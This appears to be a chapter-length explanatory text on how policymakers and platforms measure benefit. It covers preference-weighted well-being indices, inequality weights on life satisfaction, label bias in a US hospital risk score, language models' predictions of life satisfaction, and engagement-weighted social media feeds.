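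Choices and predicted well-being still often ranked two programmes in the same order. Two scores can do this while giving prestige different weights, particularly if one programme is better in most respects. Life satisfaction may therefore be good enough for choosing between two policies but not for putting a price on something. If it gives money less weight than people do, the sum needed to make up for a flood will be larger. This could partly explain why the Treasury's flood values were higher when based on life satisfaction than on stated preferences.

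Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017) asked the question more directly in a large population survey, *Would you choose to be happy?*, which Benjamin and his co-authors cite as further evidence that people will sacrifice happiness for other things.

### Building an index from trade-offs

If people want many things, a benefit function could include all of them and weight them by what people say they would choose. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) estimated weights for 126 aspects of well-being as a step towards such an index.

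A participant first rates three aspects of her life over the past year, such as her financial security, from 0 ("lowest level possible") to 100 ("highest level possible"). She then chooses between pairs of small changes from those ratings. She might choose between raising her financial security from 58 to 62 and raising her physical health from 70 to 72. The changes range from 1 to 8 points, and in about half of the choices both aspects get worse.

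The model assumes a respondent picks the change worth more to her. Let *M* be the value to her of one point of an aspect (its marginal utility), and let Δ be the number of points on offer. She chooses aspect *j* over aspect *k* if *M*ⱼΔⱼ > *M*ₖΔₖ. If she prefers 2 points of health to 4 points of financial security, but prefers 6 points of financial security to 2 points of health, then a point of health is worth between 2 and 3 points of financial security to her.

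People are not perfectly consistent, so the model estimates the probability that she chooses *j*:

*P* = Φ[(ln *M*ⱼ − ln *M*ₖ + ln(Δⱼ/Δₖ)) / σ].

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ measures how erratic her choices are. If the two changes are worth the same to her, the expression in square brackets is 0 and the probability is one half. The researchers can infer only the ratios between weights from choices, so they set the average aspect's weight to 1.

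To compare policies, an analyst would multiply the change in each aspect by its weight and add up the results. Suppose a council can offer a group of people either evening classes or debt advice. The weights and effects in this table are invented.

| Aspect | Value of a point | Effect of evening classes | Effect of debt advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life satisfaction | 2 | +4 | +2 |
| Financial security | 6 | 0 | +3 |
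| Friendships | 3 | +3 | 0 |
| Change in index | | 8 + 0 + 9 = 17 | 4 + 18 + 0 = 22 |

The classes raise life satisfaction twice as much as the debt advice does, but the debt advice scores higher on the index because it improves something people value highly.

### What people weighted most

Benjamin and colleagues chose the 126 aspects from a list of more than 2,000 that they had compiled to cover anything a person might care about. They collected over a million choices from 3,358 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The main estimates use 574,282 choices by the 896 people who completed enough of the survey to cover every aspect. These people were more likely than other Americans to have a degree and less likely to be Black or Hispanic. They were probably also more patient than most, since each made about 640 choices.

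Family well-being, financial security and health ranked highest, with many aspects in these areas worth 5 to 20 times as much per point as the average aspect. Among parents, their children's health was worth 67 times the average. Happiness, life satisfaction and similar measures were worth only about 1.6 to 2 times the average. Social status, feeling generous and trusting the nation's courts ranked near the bottom.

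A point might not mean the same thing for every aspect, so the researchers repeated the analysis using standard deviations instead of points. The ranking hardly changed. Men and women, richer and poorer people, and people with more and less education gave similar weights on average, although individuals within each group differed a lot.

For many aspects of well-being, people who rated themselves lower placed more value on an extra point. An index with one set of average weights ignores this, so it will undervalue help for the people who are worst off on those aspects. The weights also describe only small changes. Evaluating a policy that took someone from destitution to comfort would require weights that fall as the person's ratings rise.

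Benjamin and colleagues conclude that focusing only on life satisfaction has a major limitation. The evidence for this is weaker than the low weight on life satisfaction suggests, because the survey asked people to imagine one aspect of their lives changing while the others stayed fixed. A mother who considers a one-point change in life satisfaction while her health, savings and children's lives stay the same is valuing only the satisfaction itself. But the Treasury uses life satisfaction as an indicator, expecting better health or more money to show up in people's ratings. An indicator can be good evidence of welfare even if people care little about it for its own sake.

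The result counts against the claim that life satisfaction is all people want. If it were, they would place no value on better health once their satisfaction was held fixed. Life satisfaction could still be a good indicator of what people want if it responds to health, money and family roughly as much as people care about them. The residency study tested this more directly and found substantial differences.

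### Comparing the weights with other answers

To check the weights, Benjamin and colleagues invited earlier participants to rate the aspects directly in a further survey. The weights, on a logarithmic scale, correlated at 0.84 with answers to "How important is this aspect to you?" The correlation was 0.87 when the question asked how valuable a little more would be, given how much the person already had, and 0.93 when it asked how much they would give up to get more.

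This is good evidence of convergent validity. The correlation was highest for the question that most resembled the trade-offs, which also suggests that people understood them. But all the answers came from the same pool of people describing what they cared about, so the comparison could not detect a bias that affected every question.

One such bias is the wish to look good. The researchers asked whether someone would downplay how much they wanted each aspect to avoid looking bad. The answers explained 15% of the variation in the weights, and adjusting for them left the ranking of aspects largely unchanged. However, this question is better at detecting desires people hide, such as wanting to earn more than their neighbours, than desires they exaggerate. Parents have no reason to hide concern for their children's health, so the question would not show whether they overstate it.

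### Whether every point of satisfaction counts equally

A government could also keep life satisfaction as its measure and ask the public how much a one-point gain should count at each level. Layard and Oparina (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults on this in *What is the public's social welfare function?*. They fixed the value of moving someone from 2 to 3 at 100 and asked people to rate the other steps from 0 to 100. The table gives the median answers.

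| Step | 2→3 | 3→4 | 4→5 | 5→6 | 6→7 | 7→8 | 8→9 | 9→10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

Layard and Oparina summarised the answers with a formula in which the value of an extra point for someone at level *U* is proportional to *U*^(−α). If α is 0, every point counts equally, as in the Treasury's method. Higher values of α give more priority to people with low scores. They estimated α at 0.48, which makes a point for someone at 9 worth (2/9)^0.48 ≈ 0.49 times as much as a point for someone at 2. Using this estimate is close to measuring social welfare by adding the square roots of people's scores.

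Suppose everyone in one town has a life satisfaction of 7, while in another town half the people are at 4 and half are at 10. Both towns average 7, but the average square root is √7 ≈ 2.65 in the first town and (√4 + √10)/2 ≈ 2.58 in the second. The second town is therefore as well off as if everyone there were at about 6.7, so its inequality is equivalent to a loss of about a third of a point per person.

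The weights can also change which policy looks best. In Layard and Oparina's example, one policy moves 1,000 people from 2 to 3 and another moves 1,500 people from 8 to 9. The second policy produces the larger unweighted gain, but with the public's weights the first scores 100,000 and the second 75,000.

The task was hard, and 21% of respondents said the questions made no sense to them at all. These people tended to value every step about equally, with an estimated α of −0.10. Among those who said the questions made complete sense, α was 0.61, so the overall figure may understate how much the public cares about inequality. Very satisfied people cared less about inequality, with an α of 0.14 among those who rated their own lives 10.

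In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) used standard gambles, like those used to value health, instead of ratings. They described five imaginary lives to 300 UK adults, who typically rated them 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Participants then answered gamble questions about these lives, first for themselves, in a medical decision, and then as a policymaker whose choice would leave some people better off and others worse off.

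Suppose someone is indifferent between a guaranteed life at 6 and a gamble with a one in five chance of a life at 4 and a four in five chance of a life at 8. If 4 has utility 0 and 8 has utility 1, then 6 has utility 0.8, so moving from 4 to 6 adds four times as much utility for her as moving from 6 to 8.

Most participants were cautious for themselves and even more cautious for others. In gambles that didn't involve death, 79% were averse to risk in their own lives, 87% were averse to inequality in society, and 73% were more averse to the inequality than to the risk. Aversion to inequality was almost uncorrelated with political views. The gap between personal and social answers also matters for the QALY, because NICE uses people's answers about their own health to set priorities for everyone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that AI systems making decisions for other people should be similarly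 cautious, and say that humans should supervise any system that needs such utilities.

UK life satisfaction averaged 7.45 in the study's data. Based on participants' choices in the personal gambles, the actual distribution was only as good as everyone scoring 6.99 or 6.80. Based on the social gambles, it was only as good as everyone scoring 6.53 or 5.69. The first figure in each pair uses the average utility curve and the second uses the median.

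These estimates imply a much stronger preference for helping the least satisfied than Layard and Oparina found. If moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, moving someone from 8 to 10 is worth over 50 in Layard and Oparina's survey but only about 2 to 13 in the gambles. Some of the gap may come from people overestimating small risks, since the gambles included chances as low as one in a million. When Cooper and colleagues adjusted for this, the difference between the average and its equal equivalent fell from 0.46–1.76 points to 0.30–0.74. A more extreme adjustment reduced it to at most 0.36.

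The ratings in Layard and Oparina's survey may overstate the value of lower-rated steps in life satisfaction relative to higher-rated ones. Benjamin and colleagues found that the importance ratings people give to aspects of life rise roughly with the logarithm of each aspect's weight, so equal differences in rating correspond to equal ratios of value. If people rate steps in life satisfaction the same way, a step rated 49 could have much less than half the value of a step rated 100. This is speculative, because that finding compared different aspects of life, not steps on a single scale.

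Both studies imply that averages make an unequal society look better than most people think it is, though they disagree about how much. It is unclear why people give more weight to the lower steps. They may think that worse-off people deserve priority, or that the lower steps represent larger changes in satisfaction. An agency that used these weights and corrected the scale for uneven steps could therefore make the same adjustment twice.

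### Hypothetical answers

Benjamin and colleagues defend hypothetical choices by citing an experiment on beef steaks. People overstated how much they would pay in total, but not how much more they would pay for a better steak, and an index needs these relative values. This is only mildly reassuring, because people buy steaks regularly, whereas hardly anyone has had to choose between their family's happiness and having their traditions honoured. Even for a decision as concrete as a newborn's vaccination, hypothetical choices did little to identify which Dutch parents would refuse.

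People may understate how much they care about status when a survey asks about it. Status had some of the lowest weights in the trade-off survey, but prestige mattered to medical students when they submitted residency rankings that neither their peers nor the hospitals could see. The difference could also arise because medical students are unusually ambitious or because a prestigious residency can lead to a better job. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may differ from true ones, and they propose testing the method in situations where people actually face such trade-offs.

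### Counting the same benefit twice

Suppose the council adds "not being lonely" to its index, with a weight of 3, and finds that the evening classes improve this by 3 points. The classes now score 26 and overtake debt advice, although people may have gained nothing beyond the friendships the index already counted.

Benjamin and colleagues reply that overlap does no harm as long as people value each change with everything else held fixed. Someone who considers being less lonely with no improvement in her friendships will then give it a low weight, and the sum will be correct. But such a change is hard to imagine. When people in a pilot objected that some aspects go together, the researchers added that objection to the reasons participants could give for saying a choice didn't make sense.

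Some aspects on the list cannot rise while all the others stay the same. For example, "the happiness of you and your family" cannot rise if a person's own happiness and her family's happiness both stay the same. An index that included all three would count the same happiness more than once. Choosing the aspects carefully could avoid this, but that choice would then affect the results as much as the weights do.

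Adding up the index across people creates a more serious problem. If a treatment improves a child's health, the index rises for the child and for each parent, since parents give their children's health more weight than anything else. Treating a child with two parents would then count for more than treating an orphan with the same illness. An agency could leave people's concern for others out of the index, but the index would then lose many of the aspects that people said mattered most.

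### Preferences that rest on mistakes

Trade-off questions have an advantage over ordinary choices because they concern ends rather than means. Someone may wrongly believe that a higher salary would make her financially secure, but she can still judge how much security matters to her. Researchers can then measure whether a policy improved people's security instead of relying on their forecasts of what would improve it.

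A participant may be wrong about what more security would be like. The focusing illusion could be particularly strong in this survey because participants are told to consider only the two aspects shown in each question. An aspect that sounds important could get a high weight even if people rarely notice small changes in it.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Many Cornell students said they would choose the practical career even though they expected to be happier following their passion. Benjamin and colleagues' results suggest that people may make such choices because they also want things like purpose and control. But Christopher Hsee and his colleagues argue that people choosing between options put too little weight on how they will feel and too much on features such as pay. Holding beliefs fixed cannot settle the disagreement, because a student can predict her happiness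 correctly and still give it too little weight.

When a student gives up the happier of two options, an index based on choices treats her decision as evidence that the other option is better for her. A desire theorist may accept this, but a hedonist will not. Researchers could learn more by following such students for ten years and asking whether they would make the same choice again.

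## Models trained to predict health need and life satisfaction

Benjamin and colleagues needed more than half a million choices to weight their index. Hospitals can't collect that many from their patients before deciding whom to help, so they and insurers use models trained on records they already hold. The developer has to choose which recorded quantity the model learns to predict. This quantity, called the label, is the *y* of a learned benefit function. Valuation interviews record what people want, but medical records mostly contain bills, diagnoses and test results. A model can predict any of these accurately and still direct help to the wrong people.

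### A risk score that predicted cost

In the 2010s, many US hospitals used commercial risk scores to choose patients for high-risk care management, which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The industry estimated that such tools scored about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used scores with data from a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

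The model used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical cost in the following year. Most of the industry also predicted cost, which was reasonable because sicker patients cost more on average, insurers have cost data for everyone they cover, and hospitals ran the programmes partly to save money.

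Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. If the score measured need equally well in both groups, Black and white patients with the same score should have been equally ill on average. With *H* for health and *R* for the risk score, the condition is

E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, white].

The score failed this test. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and other biomarkers also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The difference in blood sugar alone corresponds to about a 30% difference in the risk of death.

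The biomarkers are important because a count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor. If Black patients saw doctors less often, more of their illnesses would have gone undiagnosed, and the true gap would be larger than one condition.

The model predicted its label, cost, about equally well for Black and white patients, and its developers had most reason to test this. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995.

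### Why cost understated need

Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes. Poorer patients may struggle to get transport, time off work or childcare. Some Black patients distrust the health system, and have historical reasons to, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to white doctors. The hospital's data can't show how much each cause contributed. But as long as the hospital spent less on equally ill Black patients, an accurate prediction of cost had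 to understate their needs, even with more data or a more sophisticated model.

### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their label, which was total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

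| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group it selected. That group still accounted for almost as much avoidable cost, which care management is most likely to reduce. A hospital that cared only about money would therefore have had little reason to prefer total cost as the label.

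The study's best-known figure, which is larger, comes from a simulation. Removing the gap in health at the 97th percentile raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black ones, using conditions that doctors recorded in the year the score was meant to predict. This information would not be available when a real model makes its prediction, so the figure measures the size of the disparity, not the effect of retraining.

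Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking the same number of patients at random from each score level would have made the share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each level would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is a large improvement, but the score was bound to do better on a test of health once health was part of the label. The comparison also doesn't show whether the newly selected patients would have benefited from the programme.

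### Later work on biased labels

Later researchers have used the hospital score as a standard example of label bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a check on whether the model's target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. It also describes a model of stroke risk in which colon cancer screening and accidental injury were significant predictors. These don't have much to do with strokes, but they are signs that a person uses a lot of health care.

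*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* studies how the choice of risk factors affects which patients a score identifies for care management programmes. Suppose people who live near a hospital use it more than equally ill people who live far away. Adding distance to the model would improve its predictions of cost, but would lower the ranking of patients who live far away. This suggests that a developer who has to use a biased label should also choose the model's inputs carefully.

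Other researchers have built tools to compare labels before anyone trains a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests one such tool, AEquity, by using it to choose among total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels. It reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased label. This could help a hospital avoid repeating the mistake, but only if at least one candidate label is good. If none of them reflects pain or loneliness, the tool will still select the least biased one.

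### Asking language models how satisfied people are

A developer could also use a direct report of well-being, such as life satisfaction, as the label. Surveys are expensive, and many poorer countries run few of them, so some researchers have proposed using language models to estimate the answers from facts that governments already collect. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, using data on 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. They turned each person's answers into a short profile of 46 characteristics, including age, income, health, religion and how free the person felt. Four models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B) then estimated each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

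The researchers compared the language models with two simple regressions, which they fitted to 80% of the respondents and tested on the other 20%. The regressions' predictions were off by 1.37 points on average, while the language models' predictions were off by 1.57 points (GPT and LLaMA) to 1.80 points (Gemma).

The comparison favours the regressions, which had over 50,000 real answers to learn from while the language models had none. The prompt also used a scale of 0 to 10 although the survey's ran from 1 to 10, which may have added a little to the models' error. But the language models also look weak against the much cruder method of giving everyone the average score, regardless of their profile. The preprint, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, gives the standard deviation of people's answers as 2.28. If the answers followed a bell curve, the cruder method would have an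 average error of about 0.8 × 2.28 ≈ 1.8. This rough estimate suggests that Gemma's predictions were no more accurate than that method. Part of the reason is that Gemma's average prediction was a full point too low, which would be easy to correct with a few real answers.

### Where the predictions went wrong

Every method made its largest errors for people who rated their lives 4 or below, and its smallest for those who answered 6 to 8. Any method designed to keep the average error small will tend to do this, because guessing near the middle is safest when the profile leaves much unexplained. The pattern was stronger in the language models, and it is a serious fault if a government wants to use the predictions to find the people who are worst off.

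The models also underestimated differences between countries. After adjusting for people's characteristics, reported life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, but the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the United States. The models missed the unusually high satisfaction of people in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and overestimated satisfaction in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. Errors were generally larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet access, which probably contribute less of the text that models learn from.

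The models also implicitly gave too much weight to education, unemployment and poor health, and too little to income and feeling free to choose one's own life. Pataranutaporn and colleagues think that the models rely on how people write about well-being. People often write about education as a route to a good life, even though its link with life satisfaction is weak after accounting for income, health and marriage.

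To test this explanation, the researchers gave the models fabricated papers about invented circumstances, claiming for example that listening to unicorn voices made people more satisfied and having a dinosaur companion made them less so. They then added circumstances to the profiles that no paper had mentioned but whose wording fell between the two, such as befriending creatures that speak in riddles. As the wording moved from the first circumstance towards the second, GPT, Gemma and LLaMA predicted gradually lower satisfaction. The pattern reversed when the papers made the opposite claims. Claude's predictions barely changed.

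The experiment is good evidence that three of the models generalise from similar wording, but weaker evidence that this causes their mistakes about education and income. A person who believed the paper about unicorns might also expect similar creatures to have similar effects, and nobody has better evidence about those creatures.

When the researchers correctly told Claude that average life satisfaction is lower in sub-Saharan Africa, its estimates for four African countries moved towards the survey results but did not reach them. Its estimates for other regions also changed, although the researchers hadn't mentioned them.

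### Newer models and models trained on surveys

*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) repeated the prediction task with six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. In the survey, each step up a ten-step income ladder was associated with 0.22 points more life satisfaction. The models' predictions rose by 0.24 to 0.28 points per step. The earlier finding that models underrate income came from an analysis that held people's other characteristics fixed, so the two results are compatible.

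The new models' predictions still varied too little. Within income groups, people's answers had an average standard deviation of 2.17, compared with 0.86 to 1.64 for the models' predictions. Good predictions can vary less than people's answers. If a thousand people share a profile and their answers range from 3 to 10 with an average of 7, the best single guess for each of them is about 7. But a government that treated these guesses as survey answers would wrongly conclude that nobody with this profile was miserable. The models did reproduce the important pattern that satisfaction varies more among poorer people than among richer ones.

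In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did. The tendency to give typical answers may also partly explain this result. If 70% of people prefer life A to life B, a model that always picks A will agree with a random person 70% of the time, but two random people will agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A model's choice can therefore be a better predictor than another person's, even if the model knows nothing about the individual.

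Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the task. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany. The model correctly predicted both the type of a person's next major life event and their age when it happened in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the best conventional method. The gap was much smaller for the type of event alone, at 61.6% compared with 58.2%. The result is encouraging for prediction in general, but the events were things like marriages, job changes and diagnoses, so it does not show that fine-tuning would predict life satisfaction well.

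It is unclear whether fine-tuning restores the missing variation. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) concludes that it does, based on small models trained on three large surveys. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) concludes that training on survey answers erases differences between cultures. Both could be right, since a model could reproduce the overall spread of answers but vary them too little by where people live. Until researchers settle this, the approach in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) seems safer, because even a small survey would let researchers measure a model's errors and correct for them.

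### Predicting satisfaction and raising it

A government could not work out how to raise life satisfaction just from a model that predicts everyone's perfectly. Suppose a council has data on 1,000 people, half of them healthy and half chronically ill. Good health adds 2 points to life satisfaction. It also helps people earn more, so 400 of the healthy people have high incomes, but only 100 of the ill people do. A high income itself adds just 0.5 points.

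| | Healthy | Ill | Average for the income group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High income | 7.5 (400 people) | 5.5 (100 people) | 7.1 |
| Low income | 7.0 (100 people) | 5.0 (400 people) | 5.4 |

A model that uses only income will correctly predict an average life satisfaction of 7.1 for people with high incomes and 5.4 for people with low incomes. If the council treats the 1.7-point gap as the benefit of money, it will expect more than three times the true effect. It might then choose cash payments over a counselling service that costs the same and adds 1 point, even though the counselling would do twice as much good.

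The model estimates E[*S* | income = high], the average satisfaction *S* of people who have high incomes, but the council needs E[*S* | do(income = high)], the average satisfaction if somebody gave people high incomes. The two differ when another factor, such as health, affects both income and satisfaction.

Adding health to the model would solve the problem in this example, because people in equal health differ by exactly 0.5 points. The problem is harder to solve with real data. A cheerful temperament may help people both to earn more and to feel satisfied, and few surveys measure it. Satisfaction may also help people earn more. And if extra money improves people's health, perhaps by paying to heat a damp home, then comparing people in equal health leaves out part of the money's effect. A trial that gives money to people at random could reveal these errors, but testing the model on new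 people from the same population won't, because the same causes affect them too.

Language models make it especially tempting to treat a change in a prediction as the effect of a change in someone's life, because anyone can edit a profile and ask for a new prediction. Powdthavee gave each of 2,000 profiles all ten income levels in turn, leaving everything else unchanged, and Claude Sonnet 5 predicted much higher satisfaction at higher incomes. The experiment is a good test of what drives the model's predictions, which was its purpose, but it can't show what a pay rise would do for a real person. Liu and colleagues go further and present their model as a tool for exploring how lives might have gone differently. It reproduces the lower earnings of mothers, but women who have children differ from women who don't in many other ways, so deleting a birth from a woman's history would not necessarily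 show what she would have earned without the child.

Prediction is enough when the effect of an action is already known. If insulation helps everyone with a cold home, a council only needs to find the cold homes. But Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding the patients who would benefit most from care management is a causal problem. They say health systems avoid this problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

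This assumption can fail even with an unbiased label. Suppose that one patient has a 90% chance of an emergency admission, which the programme would reduce to 85%, and another has a 50% chance, which it would reduce to 20%. A perfectly accurate risk score ranks the first patient higher, although the second would benefit six times as much. To rank patients by benefit, a developer would have to train the model on the difference the programme made in a trial that offered it to some patients and not to others.

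## Social media ranking tested against users' judgements and well-being

Social media companies also rank by prediction, but they rank posts for a person instead of patients for a programme. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* reports that about 42 million people use Twitter, now called X, each day. Together they write roughly 400 million posts a day, but each person reads only a few hundred. The company earns money from advertising, so it wants people to stay, but that aim is too general to determine which post to show next. It therefore uses engagement (clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time) as a proxy.

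### How a feed turns behaviour into a score

Models trained on users' past behaviour estimate how likely a particular user is to engage with a particular post in each of several ways. The ranking algorithm multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

*score* = *w*₁ × *P*(like) + *w*₂ × *P*(reply) + *w*₃ × *P*(two minutes' viewing).

The algorithm puts the highest-scoring posts at the top of the feed. In a hypothetical example, it has to rank a friend's holiday photos and a stranger's insult about a politician.

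| | Weight | Holiday photos | Insult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a like | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of a reply | 20 | 2% | 8% |
| Chance of two minutes' viewing | 10 | 3% | 3% |
| Score | | 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 1.00 | 0.05 + 1.60 + 0.30 = 1.95 |

The insult ranks first. If the company cut the weight on replies from 20 to 2, the photos would rank first instead, scoring 0.64 to the insult's 0.51, even though the user and the predictions are the same.

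A large weight on replies is realistic. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like (cited in Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*).

If a company says that its feed gives people what they want, the weights its ranking puts on likes, replies and other actions are its benefit function. The predicted probabilities of these actions come from data on users, but nobody has asked users how much they value a reply compared with a like. Companies typically test different rankings on random groups of users and look for those that keep people coming back. The argument that the feed benefits people then rests on revealed preference, since it treats their choice to stay when they could leave as evidence of benefit.

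### Facebook's change of weights in 2018

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions". People would see more from friends and family and less from publishers and brands. The stated purpose was to make users better off, even though he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. He cited research linking contact with friends to well-being.

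The company still needed a score, and in 2021 Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* described its weights from leaked internal documents. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. But people write long comments to attack strangers as well as to console friends, and the score gave both kinds the same points.

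According to the same documents, Facebook's researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage. Misinformation and abuse were unusually common among reshared posts. Some European political parties told the company that they had made their messages more negative because negative messages now spread further.

Facebook replied that political divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, that people will exploit any ranking rule, and that it had a team working to limit the damage. The leaked research could not show how much the new weights had changed politics. Facebook's point about history is fair, but it does not answer the narrower criticism that the score failed to separate meaningful interactions from hostile ones. Facebook reduced the weight on the angry emoji in stages, to zero in 2020.

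### What Twitter users thought of their feeds

Outsiders can test a feed by asking its users about the posts in it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this with Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Twitter's algorithm at the time combined predictions of ten types of engagement.

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm had chosen for each person, without letting the person see them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, which a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, reporting what emotions each tweet's author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, whether it was political and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

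The table gives the differences between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the other political side | | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

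The last row matters most for validation because it shows that users wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it. Anger alone does not show that a feed is harming its user, because she may want to know about an injustice even if it upsets her. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed, so the ranking that increased time spent was not the one users preferred for political tweets. For tweets in general, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. The algorithm also made readers a little happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious.

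The audit compared feeds at one moment, so it cannot show whether the anger lasted. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The chronological tweets came from accounts that participants had chosen to follow, and these tweets were less angry than the ones the algorithm selected. This rules out a common defence of the algorithm, that people see angry posts only because they follow angry accounts.

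### Different behaviour, different preferences

Some forms of engagement agree with people's stated views much better than others. Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about values such as tradition, achievement and caring for others. They then used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from accounts these users followed, and looked at which posts the algorithm promoted.

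People's own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in the posts available to them but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted, so the algorithm tended to pick the posts that fitted their values least. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and it disappeared for Republicans in a repeat of the study.

The posts people liked or reposted usually agreed with their values. Replies had almost no correlation with people's values, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because people often reply to argue. If so, a large weight on replies would make the algorithm show people more of what they object to. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the researchers had only 961 engagements from 149 people and did not experiment with the weights.

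### Paying people to leave

Users' opinions of individual posts can't show whether those users would be better off without the platform. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues asked Facebook users how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate before the 2018 US midterm elections.

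These people's reported well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations when they left Facebook, even though, by the usual economic reasoning, they were giving up something worth $100 a month to them. They spent more time with friends and family, watched more television alone and knew less about the news. After the experiment ended, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the control group did and asked for less money to leave it again.

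Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, ran a much larger version before the 2020 presidential election. Meta, which owns both platforms, was a partner in the study, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. All participants had agreed to deactivate for $25 a week. A random 27% received $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest received $25 to stay away for only the first week. Because the control group was also paid to deactivate, both groups knew the study was about leaving social media, which made it less likely that only one group would give the answers it thought the researchers wanted.

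The surveys asked how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in emotional state (standard deviations) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| *p*-value, adjusted for the number of outcomes tested | 0.002 | 0.139 |
| Change in daily use of the platform | −37 minutes | −20 minutes |
| Change in daily use of all phone apps | −9 minutes | about 0 |

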